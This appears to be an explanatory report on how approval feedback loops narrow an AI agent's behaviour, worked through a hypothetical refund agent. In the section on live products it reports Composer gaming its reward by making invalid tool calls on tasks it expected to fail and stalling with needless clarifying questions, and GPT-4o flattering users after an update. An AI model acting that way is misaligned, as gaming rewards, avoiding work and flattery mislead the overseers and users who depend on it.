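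Raw examples, as opposed to rules or plans, had mixed effects on variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 ten times on their puzzle benchmark. Giving the model solved puzzles as examples roughly doubled its accuracy, from 38.6% to 76.6%, but the standard deviation between runs fell only from 3.6 points to 3.1. On simulated household tasks, over four runs, past trajectories raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 51.6% to 91.1% and cut the standard deviation from 6.7 points to 1.0. Some of that drop is automatic, because an agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary. GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 50.5% to 81.9%, and its standard deviation fell from 3.6 points to 2.6.

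An example can also make an agent's wording more uniform. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent the same prompts repeatedly to two small models and, in some runs, included the model's previous answer. Nicholson scored the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of distinct words they shared by the number of distinct words across both. At a temperature of 0.7, including the previous answer raised the score from 0.52 to 0.71 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.47 to 0.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, though almost every answer was still unique. At temperature zero, including it raised the score for GPT-4o-mini but lowered it for Llama. Nobody had approved the previous answers, so the test shows only that models repeat wording they are shown.

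### When the shop needs exact repetition

An agent that reads an exemplar still has to decide how to use it. A developer who needs exactly the same steps each time can turn an approved run into a program. Sabouri and colleagues did this for their 12 templates, and the programs called a model only for particular judgements, such as which date "Saturday" meant. The programs made the same tool calls and got the right result on every run, even when a request combined ten jobs.

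In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) found a similar contrast on 42 database questions. Three of the four agents they tested gave matching answers across three runs on only 11 to 13 questions, and the fourth did so on 26. Programs built from past runs reproduced their own output on all 456 repeated requests.

Knowing when to use the program is difficult. The software responsible for this decision wrongly accepted 2.6% of naturally reworded requests and 26% of requests close to the limit of what the program could handle. The program then made the same error each time, which Weber and Taneja compare to a bad habit. The refund shop could safely let code calculate half of $40, but deciding whether the kettle still works may require a model or a person.

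### How exemplars add variation of their own

Two shops could start with the same agent and end up with different ones because they approved different cases first. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this on web-browsing tasks in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. They tested two methods of storing lessons from past runs, building each memory from scratch three times. The agent, GPT-5-mini, received the correct verdict after every task. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons, which covered 12 groups of tasks for each method.

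On GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with one of the memory methods. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and the 24 comparisons aren't independent because both methods share the same baseline runs. Ye and colleagues ran three more repeats of one method, and its spread was still larger in five of six groups. The effect was weaker with other models. Spread rose in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

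A lucky success early in a run can affect an agent's later behavior. In one case, when a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated driving distances from coordinates. This occasionally led to a correct answer, so the agent stored the method as a lesson. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent retrieved and used the lesson later. Sarukkai and colleagues also suspected that early successes had a lasting effect on their example stores.

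The order of tasks mattered too. In the benchmark's usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard, the better of the two methods raised success by 1.5 points, which could be chance. In two random orders, success was on average 4.5 points lower than with no memory. Customers' complaints arrive in no particular order of difficulty, so the shop's agent may not improve as the log grows.

Rewriting stored lessons can also make results vary more between runs. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 turn each solved puzzle into rules and revise them freely, the standard deviation over ten runs was 6.8 points after 400 puzzles, nearly twice the 3.6 points without memory. The standard deviation was between 3.4 and 4.9 points when the model chose what to turn into rules or worked on larger batches.

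The form and wording of an example can determine whether it helps. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compares two kinds of guidance made from the same past runs. Agents succeeded 59.1% of the time without guidance, 55.9% with records of past workflows and 61.9% with skills. According to *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), a model may answer correctly with an example but fail if one important word is missing from it.

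### Measuring variation within and between sets

Once the refund agent uses exemplars, its results can vary in two ways. It may treat the same complaint differently on two runs with the same set, and its usual answer may change when the shop replaces the set. Let p be the agent's chance of giving the right refund for one complaint with one set. For that complaint,

total variance = mean of p(1 − p) across sets + variance of p between sets

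To measure both parts, the shop can randomly divide its 680 admitted cases into four sets of 170. It then runs each of its 50 test complaints twice with each set (400 runs) and twice with no exemplars (100 runs). As in the baseline test, it estimates the variance as half the share of pairs that disagree. Suppose average success is 70% throughout and the results are as follows.

| Two runs on the same complaint | Pairs that disagree | Variance |
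|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 42% | 0.21 |
| Same exemplar set | 12% | 0.06 |
| Different exemplar sets | 30% | 0.15 |

The variance within a set is 0.06, and the variance between sets is 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09. If the shop tested only one set, it would see variance fall from 0.21 to 0.06 and might conclude that the problem was nearly solved, without learning that the next release of the set could change the outcome for many complaints. Sets of 170 probably differ from one another more than full-sized sets would, so 0.09 is likely an overestimate.

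This design measures the effect of which cases the shop selects, but it can't measure the effect of early history because all four sets come from the same log. To measure the effect of early history, the shop would have to start several agents separately and let each build its own log. Ye and colleagues considered running every task three times within each of their three runs to separate the two kinds of variance, but decided against it because it would have cost nine times as much as a single run. They paid about $25 for one pass through 812 tasks, so the shop's smaller test of 500 runs would cost about $15 at the same rate.

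To check whether a change in reliability is more than chance, the shop can run a test that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used. Let b be the number of complaints that the agent passes on every run with exemplars but not without them, and c the number it passes on every run without exemplars but not with them. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than about 5% of the time. If 15 complaints became reliable and 4 stopped being reliable, the value would be 121/19, or about 6.4.

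*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) similarly separates the sources of variation in creative writing. It attributes 36% of the variation in originality to the prompt, and 11% to 34% of the variation in output to repeated runs of the same model with the same prompt. Changing the prompt can therefore matter at least as much as chance, but the study compared prompting strategies, not example sets.

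### How strong the evidence is

Almost all of these experiments replaced the human reviewer with software that had access to the right answers. The table lists separate evidence grades for these simulated approvals and for decisions by real people.

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated approvals make agents more successful | Several models and benchmarks, but losses with shuffled tasks | Good, with exceptions |
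| They make short, recurring tasks more repeatable | One experiment with one model, three runs per task | Promising |
| They reduce run-to-run variance in general | Reductions for some agents, increases for others | Mixed |
| Separately built memories produce different agents | Higher spread with one model, weaker results with two others | Moderate |
| Real reviewers' decisions improve an agent's work | Live systems at Airbnb and T-Tech | Moderate |
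| Real reviewers' decisions reduce run-to-run variance | No repeated-run comparison | Not measured |
| Variance within and between exemplar sets | No experiment that separates them | Not measured |

The results for simulated approvals may not carry over to real reviewers. A benchmark scores the same output the same way every time, but real reviewers sometimes disagree, which could make the agent less consistent. They also sometimes share a mistake, which the agent could then repeat consistently.

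## How the loop narrows behaviour, and how to limit it

In most experiments on consistency, researchers build a set of examples and then test it. In practical use, the process repeats. Reviewers approve some outputs, those outputs guide the agent, and reviewers judge what the agent produces next. Each round favours the kinds of output that reviewers approved most often in the previous round. Over many rounds, acceptable alternatives can disappear from the agent's behaviour, a loss known as *narrowing*.

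### How small differences in approval add up

Suppose the shop's policy lets the agent settle minor damage by either refunding half the price or sending a replacement part, and both options are equally sound. The agent starts by choosing refunds in 60% of these cases and replacements in 40%. Reviewers approve 90% of the refunds but 80% of the replacements, perhaps because a replacement takes longer to check.

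Let p(x) be the share of the agent's outputs in style x, and a(x) the share of those outputs that reviewers approve. If the shop keeps what reviewers approve and the next version of the agent copies it exactly, then

p_next(x) = p(x)·a(x) / ā

where ā is the overall approval rate. A style grows if its approval rate is above average and shrinks if it is below. Here ā is 0.86, so replacements fall from 40% to 0.4 × 0.8/0.86, or 37%, in the first round. Few people would notice that change. But each round multiplies the ratio of refunds to replacements by 0.9/0.8, so replacements are down to 17% after 10 rounds and 6% after 20.

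This calculation assumes the agent copies the approved mix exactly and the shop keeps only the latest round's data. The table shows the share of replacements when the shop also keeps other data.

| What guides the next version | Start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved outputs from the latest round | 40% | 17% | 6% |
| The same, with 20% of each round drawn from the original mix | 40% | 31% | 30% |
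| The original mix plus equal batches of approved outputs from every round | 40% | 35% | 33% |

When 20% of the examples come from the original mix, replacements settle near 30%, the level at which the original data adds back as many replacements as selection removes. An agent that follows its examples 80% of the time and its original habits otherwise settles at the same level, because the equation is identical. In-context guidance therefore has some protection that repeated fine-tuning lacks, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the shop keeps the examples from every round, replacements keep falling, but more and more slowly, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total.

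### The theorem behind the example

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their setup, a person picks one of K outputs, with probability proportional to eʳ, where r is the output's reward, and the next model trains on the picks. As K grows, the outcome approaches the one given by the equation above, with eʳ in place of the approval rate.

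They proved that the average of eʳ rises towards its highest possible value and that its variance shrinks to zero. The more the rewards vary, the larger the guaranteed gain in the next round. For the refund agent the gain has an exact form:

new approval rate = ā + (variance of a)/ā

The approval rate rises from 86% to 88% after 10 rounds and 89% after 20. A manager who tracked only approvals would see steady improvement while replacements almost vanished.

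In the theorem, outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions. The loop removes alternatives that reviewers like slightly less, even if they are just as sound. In a real shop, other alternatives also disappear by chance. A random set of 50 exemplars would have about a 40% chance of missing all 12 cases of damaged products that still work. An agent that copies its exemplars exactly would then stop producing the answer used in those cases, so reviewers could not approve it in later rounds.

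Ferbach and colleagues also studied what happens when each round mixes the picks with reference data, either real data or outputs from the first model. Let λ be the amount of picked data divided by the amount of reference data. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), then in every round

D(p_t ‖ p_ref) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the current model's outputs have moved from the reference. It is zero when the two match.

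The condition is strict, requiring reference data to make up more than half of each round when people choose between two outputs, and more than three-quarters when they choose among four. The bound is loose, because with two outputs and one-third picked data it allows a divergence of 0.69, while losing replacements altogether would produce only 0.51. The refund shop can rely on the simpler guarantee that if 20% of every round comes from the original mix, replacements can't fall below 8%, which is 20% of their original 40% share.

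A reward can narrow a model's outputs without anyone intending it, as an experiment with an image generator showed. Researchers retrained the generator ten times on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, such as planes. In each round it made 50,000 images, and a simulated selection kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image was a plane, the generator ended up making only planes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the ten classes still became steadily more unequal, because its confidence was higher for some classes than others. When real images made up two-thirds of each round, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose. Reviewers could narrow an agent's behaviour in the same way if they approve whatever is easiest to check.

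### When agents learn from each other's approved outputs

With a single model, more human selection always moves the model closer to what people want. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, showed that this can fail when two models train on each other's outputs. They ran two image generators, one with a reward for warm colours and the other for cool ones. Each round started with equal amounts of real and selected data, and they then added 2,000 selected images to the warm model's 8,000. The extra images raised the warm model's score when at most 30% of its generated data came from the other model, but lowered it in a setting with a larger share.

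They also proved that two such models settle at a stable point if each round contains enough real data. The proof relies on mathematical assumptions that large neural networks don't generally meet, although the image models did settle. In their one test with language models, which was less informative, a summariser and a paraphraser were each trained only on the other's kind of text, and their scores on their own tasks hardly changed.

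The refund shop could have this problem if it pooled examples from its refund agent and a sales agent whose reviewers prefer generous offers. More reviewing could then push the refund agent away from the policy. Recording which agent produced each example would let the shop keep the two sets apart. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) suggests limiting the strongest feedback cycles between models and adding real data where amplification is worst.

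### Accumulating data or replacing it

Training models repeatedly on their own outputs can also damage quality, a problem known as model collapse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous data, later models made more prediction errors and wrote increasingly garbled text. When the new stories were added to the originals, errors stayed level or fell. Dataset size explained only part of the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the dataset grew but contained only new stories.

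For a simple linear model, they proved that the error stays below a fixed limit if data accumulate. *Position* (2025), a paper on the debate over model collapse, notes that the share of real data in an accumulating set still falls towards zero. So although a fixed share of real data is enough to keep errors under control, it isn't always necessary.

But low error doesn't guarantee variety. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but the generator no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. Also, nobody selected which stories and pictures went back into training, so the results don't cover a loop with reviewers. In the refund example, replacements still decline even when the shop keeps all its data.

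Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, measured correctness and variety separately. They trained a small model on 10,000 logical expressions that evaluate to "true", such as "not (True and False)", then trained a new model on its outputs, and repeated this for 50 generations. The share of correct expressions fell at first, then rose. When each generation trained only on the previous one's output, every expression was correct by the sixth generation, and by the 39th the model wrote the same expression every time. The table shows how much variety the outputs lost over 50 generations when the dataset was built in other ways.

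| Training data for each generation | Loss of variety |
|---|---|
| Only the latest outputs | 100% |
| Last dataset, with 10% replaced by new outputs | 68% |
| Equal parts of the original data and every earlier generation | 30% |
| Growing dataset, no fresh data or 1% fresh data in each addition | 36% |
| Growing dataset, 10% fresh data in each addition | 22% |
| Growing dataset, 25% fresh data in each addition | 11% |

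Fresh data slowed the loss but didn't stop it. The main results come from one run per setting with a model trained from scratch, so the percentages won't apply to a fine-tuned refund agent. But the experiment shows that an agent's answers can become more correct and less varied at the same time.

### Narrowing in live products

Cursor, whose code-suggestion tool learns from programmers' acceptances, also trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a live test, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. They also describe two ways the training went wrong.

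At first, Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer therefore received no penalty for failing a task if it had also made an invalid call, and it learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as negative. In the other case, part of the reward depended on the model's edits. Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. The refund shop would create the first problem if it dropped crashed runs from its log, and the second if it never counted an unnecessary handover to staff against the agent.

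OpenAI had a larger failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

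Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' reactions. The flattery was clear two days after the rollout was complete. User ratings had helped to cause it, so good ratings were weak evidence that it was absent.

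Raters' taste for familiar text can narrow a model even when they judge correctness well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and found that raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the text that a base model, trained only to predict text, considered more likely. They express the rater's score as

r = r_true + α log π₀(y | x) + noise

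where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π₀ is the base model's probability for answer y to request x, and α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models. Training on these scores, with a penalty β for moving away from the base model, makes the probability of each equally useful answer proportional to

π₀(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

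Styles that start at 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31% if γ is 2, and to 88% and 12% if γ is 5. The more common style gains share even though the raters consider both equally correct. Layout can have a similar effect. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that both people and GPT-4 favour certain formats, and that GPT-4's preferences are usually stronger.

Researchers disagree about which kind of training causes most of the narrowing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which imitation training preserved variety and preference training reduced it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that almost all the change had happened by the end of imitation training, at least when measured with an unrelated model. By that measure, one model family's stories were then 9% less surprising than its base model's, and another family's were 25% less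 surprising. Preference training added nothing to this effect, although the stories were even less surprising when measured with each family's own final model. The shop therefore can't assume that imitating approved outputs is the safer choice.

A repetitive prompt can also narrow an agent's behaviour without any training. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) reports that when Manus, a general-purpose agent, reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeats itself because its prompt is full of similar past actions, even when they no longer suit the case. Ji's remedy is to vary the wording, order and format of past steps slightly. This is a practitioner's report without measurements, but it fits the experiments in which agents copied stored cases.

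The Composer and GPT-4o failures arose in training, while Ji's arose in the prompt. The preference for familiar text is in the ratings, so it can affect both a training set and a set of prompt examples.

### Wanted and unwanted narrowing

Some narrowing is the purpose of the loop. If the agent stops refunding the full price of products that still work, it has fewer behaviours and serves the shop better. Work on mathematics by Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) suggests that a model doesn't have to give up variety to improve. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, they held a model's entropy near its starting level during training. Its accuracy kept rising and passed that of the same model trained without this control, whose accuracy soon levelled off.

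Unwanted narrowing takes several forms in the refund agent:

- It stops sending replacement parts, although some customers would rather have a working lid than $20. If parts later become cheaper than refunds, reviewers will have few recent replacements to learn from. *PRISM* (2026) makes a similar point about sampling from narrowed models, where rare but better outputs become harder to find.
- It handles rare complaints as if they were common ones, because most of its exemplars are common ones.
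- It stops asking questions or passing doubtful complaints to staff. If the shop logs decisions only on proposed refunds, these cautious actions never earn an approval. Their a(x) is zero, so in the selection equation they disappear after one round.

The agent can also become too cautious, as Composer did, so the shop needs to check whether it hands over the right complaints. A target for the total number of handovers wouldn't distinguish useful caution from avoidance. Narrowing can also make a model too confident. Jin and colleagues found that training raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers and shrank the gap between them. A shop that let refunds skip review whenever the model was confident would then let more mistakes through.

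### When trusted cases stop being reviewed

After months of good results, the shop may decide to stop reviewing refunds for late parcels. If the software records every unreviewed refund as approved, a(x) becomes 1 for that whole category, including refunds that were wrong. Late parcels will then take up a growing share of the example set, because other categories still lose some cases to rejection.

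The quality of those cases will also fall. Review had raised the share of sound refunds from 70% to 85%, and without review it falls back to 70%. Unreviewed mistakes can then become examples and lead the agent to repeat them, as happens with agents that grade their own work.

A policy change makes this worse. If the shop shortens the period for late-parcel claims, the agent may keep paying under the old rule. No reviewer will reject anything, so the category's approval rate will stay at 100%. A small spot check may not catch the problem quickly. Suppose the shop checks 10 late-parcel refunds a month and one in ten is now wrong. The sample will include at least one wrong refund in 65% of months, but if reviewers notice only 60% of the errors they see, they will find one in 46% of months.

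The shop should therefore keep unreviewed outputs out of the example set, and send the whole category back to review whenever its policy, tools or model changes.

### Measuring variety among correct outputs

The shop wants the agent to treat the same complaint alike each time, so variety between repeated runs is the wrong thing to protect. It should look at variety across different complaints for which the policy allows more than one answer. A simple measure is the chance that two correct outputs, chosen at random from such complaints, use different styles:

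diversity = 1 − Σ s(x)²

where s(x) is the share of correct outputs in style x. With refunds at 60% and replacements at 40%, diversity is 0.48. It drops to 0.28 when replacements fall to 17%, and to 0.11 when they fall to 6%. Wrong outputs don't count, so an agent can't score well by making varied mistakes.

Written replies don't fall into neat categories, but edit distance can measure how much they vary. This is the same count of changes that Yagubyan used for lists of tools, and Briesch and colleagues averaged it over all pairs of their model's outputs. Counting distinct outputs revealed the loss of variety much later. In the setting that trained only on the latest outputs, the average edit distance fell steeply while the number of distinct expressions was still stable. That number began to fall rapidly only around the tenth generation. By the 15th, about 400 of the 10,000 expressions were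 distinct, and by the 21st, fewer than 10 were.

A team that trains its own model can also track entropy throughout training, as *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends. On AppWorld's simulated everyday tasks, methods that lost entropy early produced significantly worse agents, while differences in entropy that appeared only in the last steps hardly mattered. Models that kept their entropy were also easier to train on a new task later, which would help a shop whose policy changes. In some training runs, part of the entropy loss came from rounding in the software, which limited increases in the probability of unlikely actions.

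Entropy doesn't measure success, though. In Jin and colleagues' tests, its correlation with average accuracy during training ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends watching for entropy, the share of distinct phrases and the spread of rewards all falling at once. That combination is a useful warning sign, but the spread of rewards also narrows when an agent stops making mistakes, so a team still needs to check which outputs have disappeared.

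A model judge may be poorly suited to this check. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that preference training made small judges more sensitive to length and display order, but did little to make them favour predictable stories. When asked which of two texts was more creative, one trained judge chose a word-scrambled copy of a story over the original 87% of the time.

### What limits narrowing, and what it costs

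The most direct safeguard is to handle a random share of complaints without exemplars and add the approved results to the set. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem covers a version of this, because its reference data can be outputs from the first model. In the refund example, results from these runs also pass through review, so they restore slightly less variety than the original mix would. Replacements settle at 28% of the set if the shop reserves 20% of runs, and at 20% if it reserves 10%. The agent is less accurate on the reserved complaints. If exemplars raise success from 70% to 85%, reserving 10% of complaints lowers overall success by 1.5 percentage points before review. These runs also give the shop a continuing baseline from live work. After fine-tuning, the shop would have to keep the original model available for them.

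Cases written by people can add answers that the agent no longer proposes. Briesch and colleagues found that 1% fresh data did no better than none, which supports having people write a substantial share of the cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also lists accumulating real data as one way to limit collapse. If the shop adds 100 cases a month and staff write 25 of them at 15 minutes each, the writing takes just over six hours a month. Staff should write their answer before seeing the agent's draft. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, warns that people may write differently after seeing a suggestion.

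The shop can also cap the number of exemplars for each complaint type and style. If it fixes refunds at 60% of the set and replacements at 40%, different approval rates can no longer change that balance, though they can still narrow the choices within each style. The experimental support is indirect. Jin and colleagues found that less varied training data usually led to lower entropy, and that a model trained on about 600 problems could do as well as one trained on 17,000, so discarding surplus cases may do little harm. But someone has to define the categories, and the cap won't preserve differences that nobody has thought of. A set with many rare cases may also lead the agent to treat exceptions as normal, so the shop should check its results on ordinary complaints.

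Blind re-review can show whether an approval reflected the policy or habit. A second person sees an old complaint, the order and the policy, but not the first decision, and compares a refund with a replacement, shown in random order. *Bridging the Gap* notes that people who see only one text may miss better alternatives. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that time pressure and forced answers make ratings less reliable, so reviewers need enough time and an "unsure" option. No experiment has tested whether re-review slows narrowing. Detecting a small preference also takes many decisions. For example, if reviewers approve 90% of 100 refunds and 80% of 100 replacements, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

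Independent outcome checks address the cause more directly. If cases enter the set because an audit found them sound, the two styles are equally likely to enter, and neither increases its share at the other's expense. OpenAI's experience supports using evidence other than user approval, and Cursor tracked how often Composer edited code and found that it was asking too many questions. Audits take expert time, and some outcomes aren't known until weeks later. Audits also don't restore an option that the agent has stopped proposing.

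To get more varied answers, the shop can ask the agent for several at once. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for five responses with a probability for each, then drew from the list. In creative writing, this raised variety by 1.6 to 2.1 times without making answers less accurate or less safe. When they simply asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name a US state, it answered California 95% of the time. When it listed states with probabilities, those probabilities were much closer to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The refund agent could list possible settlements on a sample of complaints so that reviewers also see the option of sending a replacement part. This takes more tokens and more of the reviewer's time, and nobody has tested it on customer complaints. Ji's method of varying the prompt takes less of both, but it could bring back some of the run-to-run variance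 that the exemplars removed.

Rollback limits the damage when the other measures fail. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on the Sunday night after the release to reduce the harm, then started returning users to the previous model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release to catch serious declines. The refund shop can restore an earlier version of its exemplar set almost immediately, but it will lose any good corrections added since. It must also set aside the approvals collected under the withdrawn version, or the same narrowing could return with the next release.

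### A monitoring table for the refund agent

Suppose the shop runs the agent four times on each of 50 ordinary complaints and 20 rare ones before every release. The agent should pass five of the rare complaints to staff. At the price Ye and colleagues paid for web-browsing tasks, the 280 runs would cost about $9. The shop measures the approval rate on live work, and diversity on correct outputs for complaints that allow either style. All the figures are invented.

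| Measure | No exemplars | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' approval rate | 79% | 85% | 86% | 87% |
| Success on ordinary complaints | 70% | 82% | 84% | 85% |
| Run-to-run variance, ordinary complaints | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Diversity among correct outputs | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Rare complaints right on all four runs | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

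Release 1 shows desirable narrowing. The agent makes fewer mistakes and repeats its successes more often, while still using both styles and handling rare complaints better. Release 2 is a warning, because diversity and rare-case results both fall even though the first three measures still improve.

The shop should stop the loop at Release 3. It should act when diversity and rare-case results both keep falling while approvals and ordinary success hold steady or rise. Suppose that, between Releases 1 and 3, nine rare complaints stopped being reliable and one became reliable. The test that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used gives (9 − 1)²/(9 + 1) = 6.4, above the 3.84 threshold, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. The shop should choose its reference release and its limits in advance, or it may be tempted to excuse a decline because the headline figures look good.

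The shop would then return to Release 1, stop adding cases automatically, and have staff regrade every case added since. Staff should first look for missing replacements and handovers, and for rare complaints that common examples have crowded out. If only diversity falls, the policy's owner can decide whether the lost style matters to customers. If success on ordinary complaints drops, the shop should withdraw the release without waiting for the other measures.
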